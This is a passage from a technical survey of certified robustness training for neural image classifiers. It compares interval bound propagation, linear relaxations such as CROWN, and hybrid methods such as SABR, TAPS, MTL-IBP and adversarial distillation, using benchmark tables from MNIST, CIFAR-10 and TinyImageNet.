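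Networks with loose bounds can do well at small budgets because a complete verifier can still certify many images. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP's bounds certify 0.62% of images for the MTL-IBP network, but branch and bound certifies 64.41%. For the IBP network, the two figures are 54.22% and 55.99%. At a larger budget, branch and bound has more cases to split, so the network itself must be easier to verify. This fits the best settings in CTBENCH for MTL-IBP, which adds a fraction of the IBP loss to a loss from attacks. The best fraction was 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

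Another result suggests that IBP networks at 8/255 are already too restricted. Mao and colleagues added an L1 penalty, a common remedy for overfitting that penalizes the absolute size of every weight. At 2/255, a small penalty raised IBP's certified accuracy from 55.45% to 55.99%, a gain within the variation between runs. At 8/255, the same penalty lowered it from 35.28% to 34.36%, a drop of about three times the standard deviation between runs. If the network had been overfitting, the penalty should have raised its accuracy.

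### Neurons that switch off

A ReLU whose input is negative throughout the ball outputs zero, so both its bounds are zero and it adds nothing to IBP's radius. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to lower the IBP loss. It is also hard to undo, because no gradient flows through a neuron that is off for every image. Earlier work found that IBP training systematically switches neurons off, and researchers took this to be one reason for its low accuracy.

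In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues measured the share of neurons that are active for unmodified images. With standard training, it was 43% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. The results complicate the earlier view, because on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did but had higher clean and certified accuracy. Having few active neurons evidently doesn't reduce accuracy on an easy task. At 0.3, TAPS and MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than at 0.1, but IBP did not.

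On CIFAR-10, the adversarial methods kept more neurons active at the larger budget, but none of the certified methods did. The harder task seems to need more active neurons, and certified training fails to provide them. This matches the clean accuracy results, where certified training does well on MNIST at 0.3 and badly on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. But this is only a correlation, since none of these experiments tested whether accuracy recovers when the neurons are forced back on.

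### Unstable neurons

De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, attribute the loss to unstable neurons. They compared adversarial training with four certified training methods: IBP, a faster version of IBP, CROWN-IBP, and the linear relaxation of Wong and colleagues. They measured robust error with AutoAttack and tested each dataset under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations, where the ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The ℓ∞ budgets were 0.1 on MNIST, 2/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet.

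Even the best certified method had a higher clean error than adversarial training, by up to 2 points on MNIST, 25 on CIFAR-10 and 35 on Tiny ImageNet. Its robust error was also higher, by up to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 on Tiny ImageNet. Certified training had the lower robust error only on MNIST with the ℓ∞ ball. CTBENCH later found that adversarial training had a slightly lower robust error in that setting, at a perturbation budget of 0.1 after training at 0.2.

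De Bartolomeis and colleagues varied one factor at a time to find out what drives the difference, using Wong and colleagues' method to represent certified training. The differences in clean and robust error both grew steadily with the budget, on CIFAR-10 and on an artificial problem whose two classes lie on concentric spheres. The main budget experiments use ℓ2 balls, where the effect is stronger, and an appendix reports similar trends for ℓ∞ balls.

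The CTBENCH figures only partly match these results. As the budget grows from 2/255 to 8/255, MTL-IBP falls further behind PGD training in clean accuracy but catches up in adversarial accuracy. The growing difference in robust error may therefore occur only with older methods or ℓ2 perturbations.

Moving the two classes' spheres closer together also widened the difference, to as much as 30 points in clean error and 35 in robust error. De Bartolomeis and colleagues then tested the direction of the permitted changes. They allowed changes along only a few random directions, then added more while keeping the budget the same. Certified training fell further behind as the set of directions came closer to including the shortest route to the other class.

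The distance between classes is a plausible factor, because an overestimated ball reaches the other class before the true ball does, but it doesn't explain the difference between datasets. Yang and colleagues found that a budget of 0.3 is 41% of the smallest distance between classes on MNIST, while 8/255 is only 15% of it on CIFAR-10. By this measure MNIST at 0.3 should be harder, yet certified training loses far less clean accuracy there. The closest pair of images from different classes may not represent the whole dataset, and classifying photographs may depend more on weak features that any robust network has to ignore.

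De Bartolomeis and colleagues argue that all three factors act by increasing the number of unstable neurons. All of a linear relaxation's error comes from these neurons, so training has to keep them from switching between active and inactive, which limits how the network can respond to small differences between images.

This can only be part of the explanation for IBP. The two-layer example above has no ReLUs, and so no unstable neurons, but IBP's radius is still twice the true one. That error arises because IBP ignores cancellation between paths, and making neurons stable doesn't remove it.

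Unstable neurons are rare after certified training. CTBENCH estimated their number by adding random noise to each image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched. This can miss some, so it gives a lower bound, while IBP gives an upper bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, between 0.97% and 1.26% of neurons were unstable in the IBP network, and between 1.53% and 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network, which has 11 points more clean accuracy. On MNIST, adversarial training left fewer unstable neurons than standard training, and certified training left fewer still. At a budget of 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many as the EDAC network.

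That is consistent with the idea that keeping neurons stable lowers clean accuracy. But when Mao and colleagues tested the networks at the same budget, training at a larger radius did not always further reduce the number of unstable neurons, so that number alone doesn't explain the extra accuracy lost at large budgets.

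## Why do tighter bounds not remove the loss?

Networks trained with linear relaxations usually have lower certified accuracy at large budgets than networks trained with IBP, and often lower clean accuracy as well, even though linear relaxations give much tighter bounds on ordinary networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) set out to explain this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*.

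### Linear relaxations as training losses

Wong and Kolter's method, from *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, starts with the triangle relaxation. Solving a linear program for every image and every wrong class would make training far too slow, so they use duality. Every linear minimisation problem has a companion maximisation problem, its dual, and any permitted solution of the dual gives a valid lower bound on the minimum. For a ReLU network, computing such a solution takes one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. With the solution they choose, each triangle in effect becomes a band between two parallel lines. If an unstable ReLU's input z ranges from l to u, the band is

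λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

The backward pass gives a lower bound on every margin, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss computed from these bounds.

Finding l and u for every neuron takes the most computation, because it needs a separate calculation for each input value and each unstable neuron. Training an MNIST classifier took about five hours on one GPU, with 100 to 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training. At a budget of 0.1, the classifier had a clean error of 1.80% and a verified error of 5.82%. Wong and colleagues later estimated the computationally demanding terms with random projections, so the computation grew in proportion to the number of neurons instead of its square. They also chained several networks into a cascade, which lowered verified error to 3.1% on the same task and to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but raised clean error.

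CROWN, a related relaxation also published as DeepPoly, picks the lower line for each unstable neuron that leaves the smaller area. This is ReLU(z) ≥ z if u is larger than |l|, and ReLU(z) ≥ 0 otherwise. CROWN then works backwards from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden neurons. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and with its upper line if its weight is negative, which gives a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. Repeating this step gives a linear function of the pixels, with weights a and offset b. The lowest value of that function in the ball around x is a·x + b − εΣ|aⱼ|. Terms of opposite sign cancel before the absolute values are taken, so CROWN avoids the main error in IBP.

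Full CROWN repeats this backward pass for every neuron in every layer. CROWN-IBP, introduced by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, takes l and u from IBP and runs the backward pass only for the final margins. Its training loss uses a weighted average of two lower bounds on the margin:

(1 − β) × IBP bound + β × CROWN-IBP bound.

The average is also a valid bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, β stays at 1. In all other settings, β falls from 1 to 0 as ε rises, so training finishes with the plain IBP loss. At large budgets, the linear relaxation is therefore used only early in training, when IBP's bounds are loosest.

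For each method, the table gives the clean and verified error of the setting with the lowest verified error. The last column lists the results Wong and colleagues had published.

| Setting | IBP, % | CROWN-IBP, % | Wong and colleagues, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08 / 2.75 | 1.17 / 2.24 | 1.08 / 3.67 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2.12 / 8.47 | 1.82 / 7.02 | 14.87 / 43.10 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74 / 14.80 | 2.17 / 12.06 | – |
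| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.22 / 55.19 | 28.48 / 46.03 | 31.72 / 46.11 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.43 / 70.81 | 54.02 / 66.94 | 71.33 / 78.22 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 68.97 / 78.12 | 66.06 / 76.80 | – |

Wong and colleagues' relaxation matches CROWN-IBP at 2/255 but falls far behind both CROWN-IBP and IBP at 8/255. CROWN-IBP's nine-point advantage over IBP at 2/255 is partly due to the verifier, because the errors being compared were calculated from the training bounds alone. With a complete verifier and new tuning, CTBENCH found an advantage of about one point.

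### One network, five relaxations

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same small convolutional networks with five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε on an ordinary MNIST network, so a higher number means a tighter relaxation. hBox treats affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly and uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs. "CROWN-IBP alone" keeps β at 1 throughout. Each result gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

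| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST 0.1, % | MNIST 0.3, % | SVHN 8/255, % | CIFAR-10 8/255, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 97.2 / 94.6 | 95.9 / 86.8 | 41.6 / 28.9 | 39.8 / 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 95.1 / 92.7 | 95.1 / 83.7 | 35.0 / 23.6 | 36.2 / 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 2.15 | 98.5 / 93.4 | 93.4 / 75.4 | 65.8 / 27.5 | 37.4 / 24.3 |
| Wong and Kolter | 3.00 | 97.0 / 94.9 | 92.5 / 69.8 | 38.7 / 24.5 | 36.5 / 22.8 |
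| CROWN | 3.36 | 96.8 / 94.5 | 92.6 / 70.2 | 44.0 / 23.4 | out of memory |

IBP has the highest certified accuracy in all three large-budget columns. When β falls to 0 as usual, CROWN-IBP certifies 86.6% on MNIST at 0.3 and 30.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.4% and 24.3% when it does not. CROWN-IBP's success at large budgets therefore depends on dropping the tighter bound before training ends.

The SVHN column also extends the 2018 sweep, which stopped at 0.01. IBP's clean error is 58.4% at 8/255, compared with 14.82% at 0.01 for the much larger network of Gowal and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size, but clean accuracy on SVHN evidently also falls steeply. Only CROWN-IBP keeps clean accuracy as high as 65.8% at 8/255, largely because it was the only method that did better with half the weight on the clean loss.

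A relaxation that gives tighter bounds on ordinary networks can give looser ones after training, because training adapts a network to the bound used in its loss. Zhang, Chen and colleagues checked an IBP-trained MNIST network at a perturbation budget of 0.3 and found a verified error of 10.68% with IBP's bounds and 65.26% with CROWN's. Only hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that when one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best possible weights under it certify at least as many images. If hBox certifies fewer images than IBP, the optimiser must therefore have failed to find the best weights for hBox.

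### A bound that jumps

Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to the training loss being discontinuous and sensitive to small weight changes. Both properties occur in a network with one ReLU. Let the output be y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, where the input x lies between −1 and 1 and w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 1, the input to the ReLU ranges from w − 1 to w + 1, and the lowest output is always 1.

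CROWN's lower line depends on which end of that range is farther from zero. If w is zero or negative, CROWN uses ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and gets the correct bound, 1. If w is even slightly positive, it switches to ReLU(z) ≥ z, and the bound becomes (w − 1) + 1 = w. Wong and Kolter's band has λ = (1 + w)/2 and gives a bound of (1 + w²)/2.

| w | True minimum | IBP | Wong and Kolter | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
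| −0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.545 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0.545 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose training lowers the loss by lowering this bound. Starting from w = 0.3, gradient descent reduces w, and the CROWN bound falls towards 0. Once a step takes w past zero, the bound jumps back to 1. It is flat there, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot move w back. The gradient at w = 0.01 does not show that the jump is near. A large network has many unstable ReLUs, each with its own switching point.

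Wong and Kolter's bound never jumps, but it curves where IBP's bound is straight. The curvature compounds in deeper networks because λ is a ratio of bounds that already depend on earlier ratios. Jovanović and colleagues measure sensitivity by the highest power of a weight change that can appear in the output bound. This power is 1 for IBP because its bound is made of straight pieces. For Wong and Kolter's relaxation and for CROWN, the power can exceed a trillion under their formula in a five-layer network 400 neurons wide. This is a worst case and the actual curve may be far simpler, but a complicated loss can have many poor local optima.

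In 2021, Lee and colleagues made the related argument that tighter relaxations make the loss less smooth, in that it varies more along the path of training. Their theory assumes that the loss is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it can change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the weights. Jovanović and colleagues object that the theory doesn't cover hBox, CROWN or CROWN-IBP alone, because all three have jumps.

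The best evidence that jumps matter comes from a controlled experiment. Jovanović and colleagues widened every IBP interval by a fixed amount, then tested versions that added jumps but never widened the intervals by more than that amount. At one level of looseness, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images at a perturbation budget of 0.3. A version with a few jumps and slightly tighter bounds certified 81.8%, and the one with the most jumps certified 57.0%. This suggests that jumps can seriously harm training, though mainly when there are many of them.

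The comparison between hBox and IBP is less convincing. hBox was 3.1 points behind IBP in the main MNIST result for the convolutional network, but slightly ahead when both were trained on 10% or 50% of the data. Removing one bad property from a relaxation usually made another worse, and no modified relaxation beat IBP.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues had a different explanation: linear relaxations over-regularise. In a small MNIST network trained with Wong and colleagues' method, the second-layer weights did not grow during training, and at about ε = 0.2 they began to shrink slightly while verified error rose. With CROWN-IBP, the weights grew throughout training. The two explanations are compatible, since a loose bound and a difficult loss can both limit a network's performance.

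### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should let tighter relaxations do better. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + η), with η drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

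Averaging turns a jump into a slope and makes sharp dips shallower. The smoothed loss has derivatives of every order if the original doesn't grow too fast. On one small network, a σ of 0.000001 left CROWN's loss rough, 0.00005 removed an unwanted local minimum, and 0.0005 flattened almost all of it.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimated it in two ways. PGPE, which needs no gradients, draws random changes to the weights, measures the loss after adding and after subtracting each change, and moves the weights in the directions that lowered the loss. RGS averages ordinary gradients at a few randomly shifted sets of weights, in practice two.

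The table shows certified accuracy for a very small convolutional network, with 5,200 weights on MNIST and 6,800 on CIFAR-10. A complete verifier measured the certified accuracy of every network, so differences between the training bounds did not affect the measurement.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary, % | IBP, PGPE, % | CROWN, ordinary, % | CROWN, PGPE, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 87.02 | 90.04 | 91.53 |
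| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 74.00 | 66.69 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 34.09 | 36.72 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 21.75 | 22.97 | 22.19 |

Switching from ordinary gradients to PGPE changes the best method from IBP to CROWN in all four settings. This supports the idea that the optimiser is part of the problem, but the ranking changes partly because PGPE lowers IBP's accuracy by three to four points. At 8/255, PGPE also lowers CROWN's accuracy, and IBP trained with ordinary gradients remains the best method at both large budgets.

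The gain is clearest on an even smaller MNIST network, with about 1,100 weights. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGPE raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 68.47% to 85.00%, compared with 82.46% for ordinary IBP and 82.66% for RGS. PGPE may have done better than RGS because RGS can miss the jumps when the gradients it averages are zero on both sides.

PGPE also takes an extremely large amount of compute. With 256 loss evaluations per update, it needed 304 GPU hours to train the 5,200-weight network on MNIST at a budget of 0.1. Quadrupling the evaluations increased this to 1,192 hours and raised certified accuracy from 94.19% to 94.50%. RGS can be up to 40 times faster than PGPE and only doubles the compute needed for CROWN training, but CROWN already takes too much compute for the seven-layer network in CTBENCH.

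Balauca and colleagues could train a five-layer network with RGS. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, RGS raised CROWN's clean accuracy from 65.43% to 67.88% and its certified accuracy from 53.16% to 54.91%. On a wider version of the network, CROWN with RGS reached 72.64% clean and 59.34% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 70.60% and 56.36% on the same network.

The gain disappeared at 8/255. The five-layer network trained with CROWN and RGS had 40.10% clean and 25.25% certified accuracy, below IBP's 41.05% and 29.12%. Starting from the IBP-trained weights gave 41.66% and 29.25%, barely above IBP alone.

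Balauca and colleagues suggest that large budgets require stronger regularisation to make a network certifiable, but their own figures don't fit that well. The CROWN network, trained with tighter bounds, kept only 25.93% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy is below what IBP certified. A better verifier could add at most 0.68 points to its certified accuracy, so the difficulty of proving robustness explains very little of the shortfall. Smoothing may have been too crude to find better weights, or something else about tight relaxations may hinder training at this budget.

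### Where tighter relaxations can win

The paradox is rare at small budgets. In a dense MNIST network at a budget of 0.1, Jovanović and colleagues certified 92.5% of images after training with Wong and Kolter's relaxation and 89.5% after training with IBP. At 0.3, the order reversed, with 64.2% for Wong and Kolter's relaxation and 74.0% for IBP. On the five-layer CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, CROWN training without smoothing beat IBP by 10.5 points in clean accuracy and 7.8 points in certified accuracy.

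Fewer ReLUs are unstable in a small ball, so the loss should have fewer switching points. IBP's restrictions on the weights also help less there, as the results on propagation tightness showed. Depth also seems to matter, since errors in interval bounds accumulate from layer to layer. On the very small network in the table above, ordinary IBP was still one point ahead of CROWN at 2/255.

Linear relaxations should do better than IBP against ℓ2 perturbations. Under an ℓ2 budget, an attacker who spends the whole budget on one pixel cannot change any others. IBP can compute correct intervals for the first layer, but after that it assumes all neurons can reach their extremes at once. If 784 neurons each copied one pixel, the corners of IBP's box would be 28 times as far from the centre as the farthest point the attacker could reach. A linear relaxation writes the bound in terms of the pixels and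 applies the ℓ2 budget there.

Jovanović et al. and Balauca et al. tested the paradox only on ℓ∞ balls, so their results don't show how far it extends to ℓ2 balls.

### What convex relaxations cannot bound exactly

Better optimisation would still leave some limits that hold for every choice of weights and others that hold for every choice of relaxation. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that IBP cannot prove. For any radius α below 1, they also construct a set of points separated by distance 2 that no network with one hidden layer can classify with an IBP certificate at radius α. The balls of radius α around these points don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists. The number of points needed grows no faster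 than 1/α.

On that scale, balls around the closest points meet at radius 1, and the usual budgets are well within the theorem's range. By the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a radius of about 0.3, and a budget of 0.3 on MNIST corresponds to about 0.8. But the theorem concerns a specially constructed set of points and a network with a single hidden layer. The networks in CTBENCH have seven layers and certify more than 93% of MNIST test images at a budget of 0.3.

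Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks with IBP certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This doesn't contradict the three-point theorem, because their network is built for a function and tolerance chosen in advance, while the three-point theorem shows that any given network has some true property that IBP can't prove.

Linear relaxations that treat each ReLU separately have their own limit. Baader and colleagues proved in 2024 that even the triangle, the tightest of these, cannot exactly bound any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs. One such network is

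max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 1. IBP treats x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) as if both could reach 1 at once, so its upper bound is 2. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, so the output is at most (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which can be as large as 1.5. The earlier two-input network did not have this problem because its margin depends only on x₁ − x₂.

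A multi-neuron relaxation can also take x₂ into account. Since x₁ is at most 1, the ReLU's output is at most 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ gives the exact bound, 1. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves more generally that any function made of finitely many linear pieces can be written as a ReLU network that the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation bounds exactly. The construction already uses the exact answer, so it is not a practical method.

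They also prove that these relaxations fail on other networks. In their example, a first layer can output the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, whose true minimum over the reachable points is 1. The relaxation includes (1, 1), where this function is 0, so its lower bound is at most 0. Scaling up the output weights makes the error arbitrarily large. Considering several layers together doesn't fix this unless the relaxation covers the whole network. If it covers any smaller fixed fraction of the layers, inserting enough layers that only copy their input puts the two important parts too far apart for it to cover both.

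None of these theorems limits certified accuracy at a given budget, because a certificate doesn't need an exact bound. If the true worst margin is 0.4, any lower bound above zero certifies the input. Training can also avoid the networks on which a relaxation fails, and branch and bound can split the cases that remain. The theorems do explain why a tighter relaxation can never replace branch and bound altogether. The worst-case number of subproblems is never higher with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron relaxations, and in one example it is exponentially lower.

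Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may also work better, but they leave practical algorithms to later work. PGPE could in principle use such bounds because it needs no gradients, but the computation required would limit it to very small networks.

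## Do methods that combine attacks with bounds soften the trade-off?

Tighter relaxations do worse than IBP at large budgets, but IBP restricts the weights more than small budgets require. SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP (all in the CTBENCH table) keep IBP but reduce its influence on training by combining it with an attack. The trained networks often have loose interval bounds, so researchers certify them with a complete verifier.

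### A training loss between two bounds

The combined methods train on a loss between the attack loss, a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the IBP loss, an upper bound. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call such a loss expressive if raising a single coefficient α from 0 to 1 increases it continuously from the attack loss to the IBP loss. They argue that being able to choose any point in between matters more than the exact formula.

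However, the combined loss is no longer a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the two-input network at ε = 0.3, the attack that stopped early gave a loss of 0.44 and IBP gave 0.80, while the true worst case was 0.51. An average with 10% of the weight on IBP is 0.47, which is below the true worst case. IBP would need at least 21% of the weight for the average to reach 0.51, but on a real network nobody knows the true worst case, so the required weight can't be calculated this way.

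The certificates are still sound, because the verifier examines only the finished network. A bad choice of α can make a network inaccurate or hard to certify, but it can't produce a false certificate.

### SABR: a small box around an attacked point

Müller and colleagues introduced SABR in 2023. A coefficient λ between 0 and 1 sets the size of the small box to which SABR applies IBP, and the loss for one image takes four steps:

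1. Attack the image within the ball of radius ε.
2. Clip the attacked image to within (1 − λ)ε of the original.
3. Take the box of radius λε around the clipped image. The clipping ensures that this box lies inside the ball.
4. Pass the box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting worst-case logits.

Suppose the attack on the two-input network at ε = 0.3 reached (0.2, −0.2) and λ is 0.5. Clipping moves the point to (0.15, −0.15), so the small box covers x₁ from 0 to 0.3 and x₂ from −0.3 to 0. x₁ is never below x₂ in this box, so one of the two ReLUs always outputs zero. IBP then finds a lowest margin of 0.4, which is the true worst case for the whole ball, whereas IBP on the whole ball gave −0.2.

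With λ = 0.1, the small box extends only to (0.23, −0.23), and IBP's bound of 0.54 is above the true worst margin. A small box gives narrower intervals and fewer unstable neurons, but the loss can miss dangerous points that the attack didn't come close to.

### TAPS: bounds first, then an attack

TAPS splits the network by depth. IBP passes the whole ball through the early layers, which gives a box of possible values for the neurons at the split. PGD then searches that box, once for each class, for the values that raise the loss most in the later layers. This can overestimate the worst-case loss, because the box can contain combinations of values that no image in the ball produces, but it can also underestimate it, because the search can miss the worst combination. TAPS relies on these errors partly cancelling. A variant, STAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

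Replacing IBP with PGD in the later layers can't correct an overestimate from the early layers, as the two-input network shows. If the network is split after the ReLUs, IBP's bounds allow both ReLUs to output 0.6 at once. The rest of the network is linear, so PGD easily finds that corner, and the margin is −0.2 again.

TAPS and STAPS also take longer to train. De Palma and colleagues list training times of about 39 hours for STAPS and about 5 hours for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, although the hardware differed. In CTBENCH, STAPS had slightly lower clean and certified accuracy than MTL-IBP at that budget.

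### MTL-IBP: a weighted sum

MTL-IBP, the simplest of the three methods, computes the attack loss and the IBP loss over the whole ball and adds them with weights 1 − α and α. De Palma and colleagues proposed it with two variants. CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses. In the table, A and B are the attack loss and the IBP loss, and a and b are the corresponding margins.

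| Method | Training loss | Two-input example, α = 0.5 | CIFAR-10 2/255, clean / certified, % | CIFAR-10 8/255, clean / certified, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | (1 − α)A + αB | 0.62 | 80.11 / 63.24 | 53.35 / 35.44 |
| CC-IBP | loss at margin (1 − α)a + αb | 0.60 | 80.09 / 63.78 | 53.71 / 35.27 |
| Exp-IBP | A^(1 − α) × B^α | 0.59 | 80.61 / 61.65 | 53.97 / 35.04 |

The results are close, which supports the view that the exact formula matters little. Exp-IBP's lower certified accuracy at 2/255 may be due to tuning, since De Palma and colleagues found the method extremely sensitive to α at that budget.

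Other parts of the training matter more. Fan and Li tried the sum with α = 0.5 in 2021, training the network in stages, and IBP certified 26.22% of images at 8/255. With the same α, IBP certifies 34.61% for a network trained with MTL-IBP. De Palma and colleagues attribute much of the difference to better starting weights and to a penalty that keeps the bounds from growing too wide early in training.

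Using a single-step attack during training worked slightly better than eight steps of PGD at 8/255, but PGD gave better networks at 2/255, where leaving out the attack altogether did the most harm.

### What happens as α falls

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives the clearest account of how α affects all three accuracies. It introduces AD-CERT, a relative of MTL-IBP, and compares AD-CERT models trained on TinyImageNet at a budget of 1/255 with eight values of α, from 0.05 down to 0.0005. As α fell, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then dropped steeply.

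Over the first part of that range, lowering α raises clean accuracy without reducing certified accuracy, because the IBP term is so strong there that it lowers clean accuracy without helping the verifier certify more images. The trade-off begins only where certified accuracy starts to fall. Melis and colleagues used an α of 0.005 for their final TinyImageNet network.

De Palma and colleagues varied α on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on the first 1,000 test images. Clean accuracy again rose steadily as α fell. MTL-IBP best balanced clean and certified accuracy with an α between 0.001 and 0.01 at 2/255, but around 0.5 at 8/255. AD-CERT similarly uses 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

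Even with an α of 0.01, IBP can contribute far more than 1% of the loss, because the IBP loss can be many times the attack loss when the interval bounds are loose. De Palma and colleagues compared the training loss with a much closer estimate of the worst-case loss, which they computed with branch and bound on 100 held-out images. At 2/255, the best networks came from training losses above this estimate, even though the largest α they tried was 0.03. At 8/255, the best networks came from training losses below it. So the training loss that best approximated the worst-case loss did not give the best network at either budget.

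### Why large budgets need a large α

With a small α, the interval bounds stay loose, and the verifier has to certify the images they miss, which it often can at small budgets. For the published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, fast bounds alone certified 51.35% of test images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.24%. At 8/255, the increase was only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

The increase at 8/255 is small partly because the large α had already made that network easy to certify. But a smaller α doesn't increase the gain from the verifier, as shown by adversarially trained networks, which correspond to an α of zero. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, ran branch and bound on four such networks, using the first 500 test images. Branch and bound certified 17.4% of the images on TinyImageNet at 1/255, 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none on CIFAR-10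 at 8/255. It also certified none at 1/255 on ImageNet64, a set of small photographs in 1,000 classes, so a small budget alone doesn't make a network easy to certify.

A larger ball creates more cases to split and loosens the bounds in each one, so the verifier needs more splits to rule a case out. At 8/255, it reached the ten-minute limit per image long before it had made enough splits. Training therefore has to make the bounds narrow, which requires a large α and brings back the restrictions on the weights that lower clean accuracy under IBP.

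### Learning from a robust teacher

Adversarially trained networks are hard to certify but more accurate than certified networks. Two recent methods therefore use knowledge distillation, which trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In both methods, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

De Palma's CC-DIST compares the teacher and student networks at the last hidden layer. For each student neuron, it forms an interval by taking a weighted average of the neuron's value on the attacked image and each of its IBP bounds, with the same α as CC-IBP. The penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's value for that neuron on the unmodified image to the farther end of the interval. Training adds the sum of these penalties over the neurons to the CC-IBP loss.

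The table gives clean, AutoAttack and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The figures for CC-IBP and CC-DIST are averages over six runs. The teacher's certified accuracy is for the first 500 test images.

| Budget | CC-IBP, % | CC-DIST, % | Teacher, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.83 / 69.03 / 63.51 | 81.59 / 70.62 / 64.43 | 88.23 / 73.26 / 1.2 |
| 8/255 | 54.13 / 36.06 / 34.89 | 55.18 / 36.40 / 35.05 | 78.16 / 41.62 / 0.0 |

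All three scores improved by more than the uncertainty between runs at 2/255, but only clean accuracy did at 8/255, by about one point. Adding a similar penalty to SABR and MTL-IBP gave no reliable improvement at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have a fundamental limit at this budget, since SortNet, a different architecture, does better there.

AD-CERT compares the outputs instead of the hidden neurons. Its loss is

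(1 − α) × KL(teacher on clean image ‖ student on attacked image) + α × IBP loss,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. Melis and colleagues prove that the first term has the same effect on training as an ordinary attack loss with the teacher's probabilities in place of the correct label. The ordinary attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always favours a larger margin. AD-CERT has a finite target. If the teacher gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 5%, the target margin between them is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother, but they did not test that explanation separately.

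The table compares AD-CERT's students with their teachers. The verifier certified none of the first ten test images for any of the teachers.

| Setting | Teacher, clean / AutoAttack, % | Student, clean / AutoAttack / certified, % |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 / 98.97 | 99.25 / 98.55 / 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 98.85 / 94.64 / 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 79.21 / 68.39 / 65.08 |
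| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 / 41.99 | 53.69 / 36.69 / 35.84 |

At 8/255 the student's clean accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's, and the IBP term causes nearly all of this kind of loss. When Melis and colleagues removed the term, the student almost matched its teacher, with clean accuracy of 88.64% at 2/255 and 77.08% at 8/255. With the term and the same teachers, clean accuracy was about 9 points lower at 2/255 (79.21%) and 24 points lower at 8/255 (53.49%).

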